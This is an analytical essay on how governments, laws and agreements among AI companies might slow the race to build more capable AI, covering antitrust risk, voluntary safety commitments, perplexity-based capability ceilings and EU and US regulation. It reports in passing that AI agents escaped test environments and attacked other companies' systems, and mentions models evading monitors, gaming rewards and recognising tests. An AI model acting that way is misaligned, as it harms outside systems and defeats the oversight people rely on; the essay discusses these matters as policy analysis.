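In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complained that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". Its rival Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

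Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. He was reacting partly to an accident at OpenAI that July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. When an accident harms outsiders, a developer's own interest in avoiding it may not be enough to make it careful.

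By June 2026 Anthropic had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. A company in a Stag Hunt would make such a promise, but so would one that never expected to have to keep it. Tech Trenches interpreted the pledge in the second way.

The assurance problem gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose six developers are in a Stag Hunt in which one developer that keeps racing spoils the pause for everyone. With the payoffs used earlier, each must be at least two-thirds sure that all five rivals will hold back. If the rivals decide independently, that requires about 92 per cent confidence in each of them.

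### A government above and a market around

The penalties that Hobbes wanted already exist for companies. A court can fine a company or freeze its bank accounts, and no developer has an army to resist with. Governments can also license and inspect companies, break them up or force them to merge. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 cut their value by trillions of dollars and split Alibaba into six. Washington and Brussels might not accept such costs, so they may not use the power they have over companies.

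Losing is also less harmful for a company than for a state. A company that falls behind can license a competitor's model, sell itself or go bankrupt, and its staff can find other jobs. The winner's advantage, *W* in the earlier model of the race, should therefore usually be lower between companies than between states. The exception is a company whose superintelligence lets it defy its own government, because its rivals would have much the same reason to fear it as states have to fear a rising power.

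Investors and the law can make a company's statements more believable. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month. Outsiders cannot check the dates, but even Tech Trenches, a scornful critic, believed that Anthropic had delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A government that announces a pause in its weapons programme faces no such risk.

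Staff move between rival AI companies and take their preferences with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described asking recruits who were attracted by one of Anthropic's responsible practices to say so to the companies they had turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this mechanism but suspected that some candidates praise a practice just to show they would fit in. If so, competitors may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

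Developers also depend on the few companies that make advanced chips. A government that controls chip sales can therefore slow a developer without entering its offices.

### When a pact may be illegal

States are free to sign a treaty that slows an arms race, but American AI companies that agreed to slow down together might violate the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exceptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection.

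In his September essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026). Public support is weak evidence of an agreement, since American courts generally allow competitors to make the same decision independently. But the suit could discourage the talks that a real agreement would require.

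Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. He is right about the steps a company can take alone, such as pausing its own training or admitting outside evaluators. But these steps do not solve an assurance problem, because a company that pauses alone still doesn't know whether its rivals will pause too. It would know under a joint limit, but the legal risk comes from joint limits.

An antitrust exemption also has risks, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could use those talks to protect their profits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

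A government can avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

### Promises without penalties

The broadest voluntary rules are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included American, European and Chinese developers, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to explain at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

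Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Few frameworks specified what capability would make the company pause, although this was a central part of the Seoul promise.

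*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded sixteen companies on promises they had made to the American government and found a similar gap. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over 50 per cent. Both studies relied on what companies had published, so they may have missed precautions that companies keep secret, and a published document doesn't prove that a company follows it.

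The Seoul arrangement has no common body to decide whether a company has kept its promises. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its promises, while Google maintained that it had kept them. Other companies had no ruling to act on, and Hadfield and Weingast's theory of law without an enforcer depends on such rulings.

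On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- controls on each model's capabilities and behaviour
- an internal team to test those controls
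- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so rivals learn little from them. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may help sustain cooperation.

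Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Some bank supervisors already have this kind of access to the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and would report incidents. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. If rivals trusted them, these evaluators could do for companies some of what inspectors do for states.

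### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready to resume.

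On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wanted the first test to be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

They proposed to measure capability mainly by perplexity, following an earlier post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then:

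log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Developers also call this score pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

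OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores on the company's own computer code. The percentages below assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average (geometric) probability given to the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
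| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This is the best argument for his measure, because a test for a known danger cannot detect an ability that nobody has thought of. He wanted developers to stay above an agreed score until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. But the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*.

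Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its loss hardly changes. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

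| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thought that developers could game the measure. Even if no one cheats, scores are hard to compare, because companies test on different texts and divide them into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.8 per token, while one that divides it into 80 scores 1.0. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but a developer could still improve its score by training on text similar to the test. Evaluators would need to test every company's models on the same secret text.

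The third objection was that a ceiling on pretraining might push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, the larger Fable 5.2 had a lower misalignment score than Haiku 5.5 (2.67 against 3.19). This gives the objection some support, though Kaplan cautioned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

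Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed using it with other measurements. The two companies therefore disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about having a limit. Kaplan would add capability tests after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Combining measurements makes the limit harder to game, but gives a company more ways to argue that it has not crossed it.

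A shared ceiling could also make the next stage of the race more dangerous. While the leaders waited, slower companies would catch up, so several might be level when the ceiling rose. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, closely matched rivals are the most tempted to cut corners. Whoever raised the ceiling would therefore need to have the next one ready.

### Regulators in Brussels and Washington

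The European Union already has a central authority over companies that sell AI there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

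A fine of three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If a company thought it had an even chance of escaping the fine, the expected penalty would be only five or six days' revenue. A lead of several months could be worth far more, so the power to close the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has the least power while developers are building their strongest models.

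The United States has no equivalent federal regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
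| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the race itself, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before its release. But most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months. Amodei's outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

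Regulators also have to decide which models to cover. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, so the threshold would miss them.

### Whom a regulator might favour

A single national regulator has strong advantages over a pact between companies. It can apply the same rule to a company that would never have signed a pact, collect penalties, and see secrets that competitors may not share. If its enforcement is reliable, the companies do not need to trust one another.

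Critics fear that such a regulator would protect the companies already in the lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04 per cent for one earning $50 billion.

A size threshold addresses much of this objection. Under a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, the rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would be exempt.

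A common limit on how fast companies advance preserves the leader's advantage, whereas a limit on how far they can advance lets others catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, though it does not make his proposal wrong.

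Regulators and evaluators can also become too close to the companies they oversee. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A public body could pay evaluators from a levy on all developers, so that no evaluator depended on money from the company it inspected. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists the influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, though he considers this one reversible.

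None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, so companies might have to satisfy several regulators. But a state could still act if the national regulator became too friendly to industry. That protection seems worth some duplication, given how much a single regulator could get wrong.

### Rivals beyond its reach

An American regulator can restrain Anthropic and OpenAI, but it cannot enter a laboratory in China. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He therefore wants to combine a slowdown with export controls that keep the lead as large as possible. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

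The American lead may be safer than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, Chinese companies at full speed would gain six months, nearly the whole lead. But if having less American work to follow slowed the Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, they would gain only three months.

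ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead, while Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. They are partly discussing different things, since a lead allows a limited slowdown but not an indefinite one.

Fear may stop the United States from using even the time it has. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead feels too small, the United States has a reason to keep racing for a larger one.

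The US government, which has authority over American AI companies, is itself competing with other states. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A president who believes this could make American companies slow down together, but he also has a reason to push them all to go faster.
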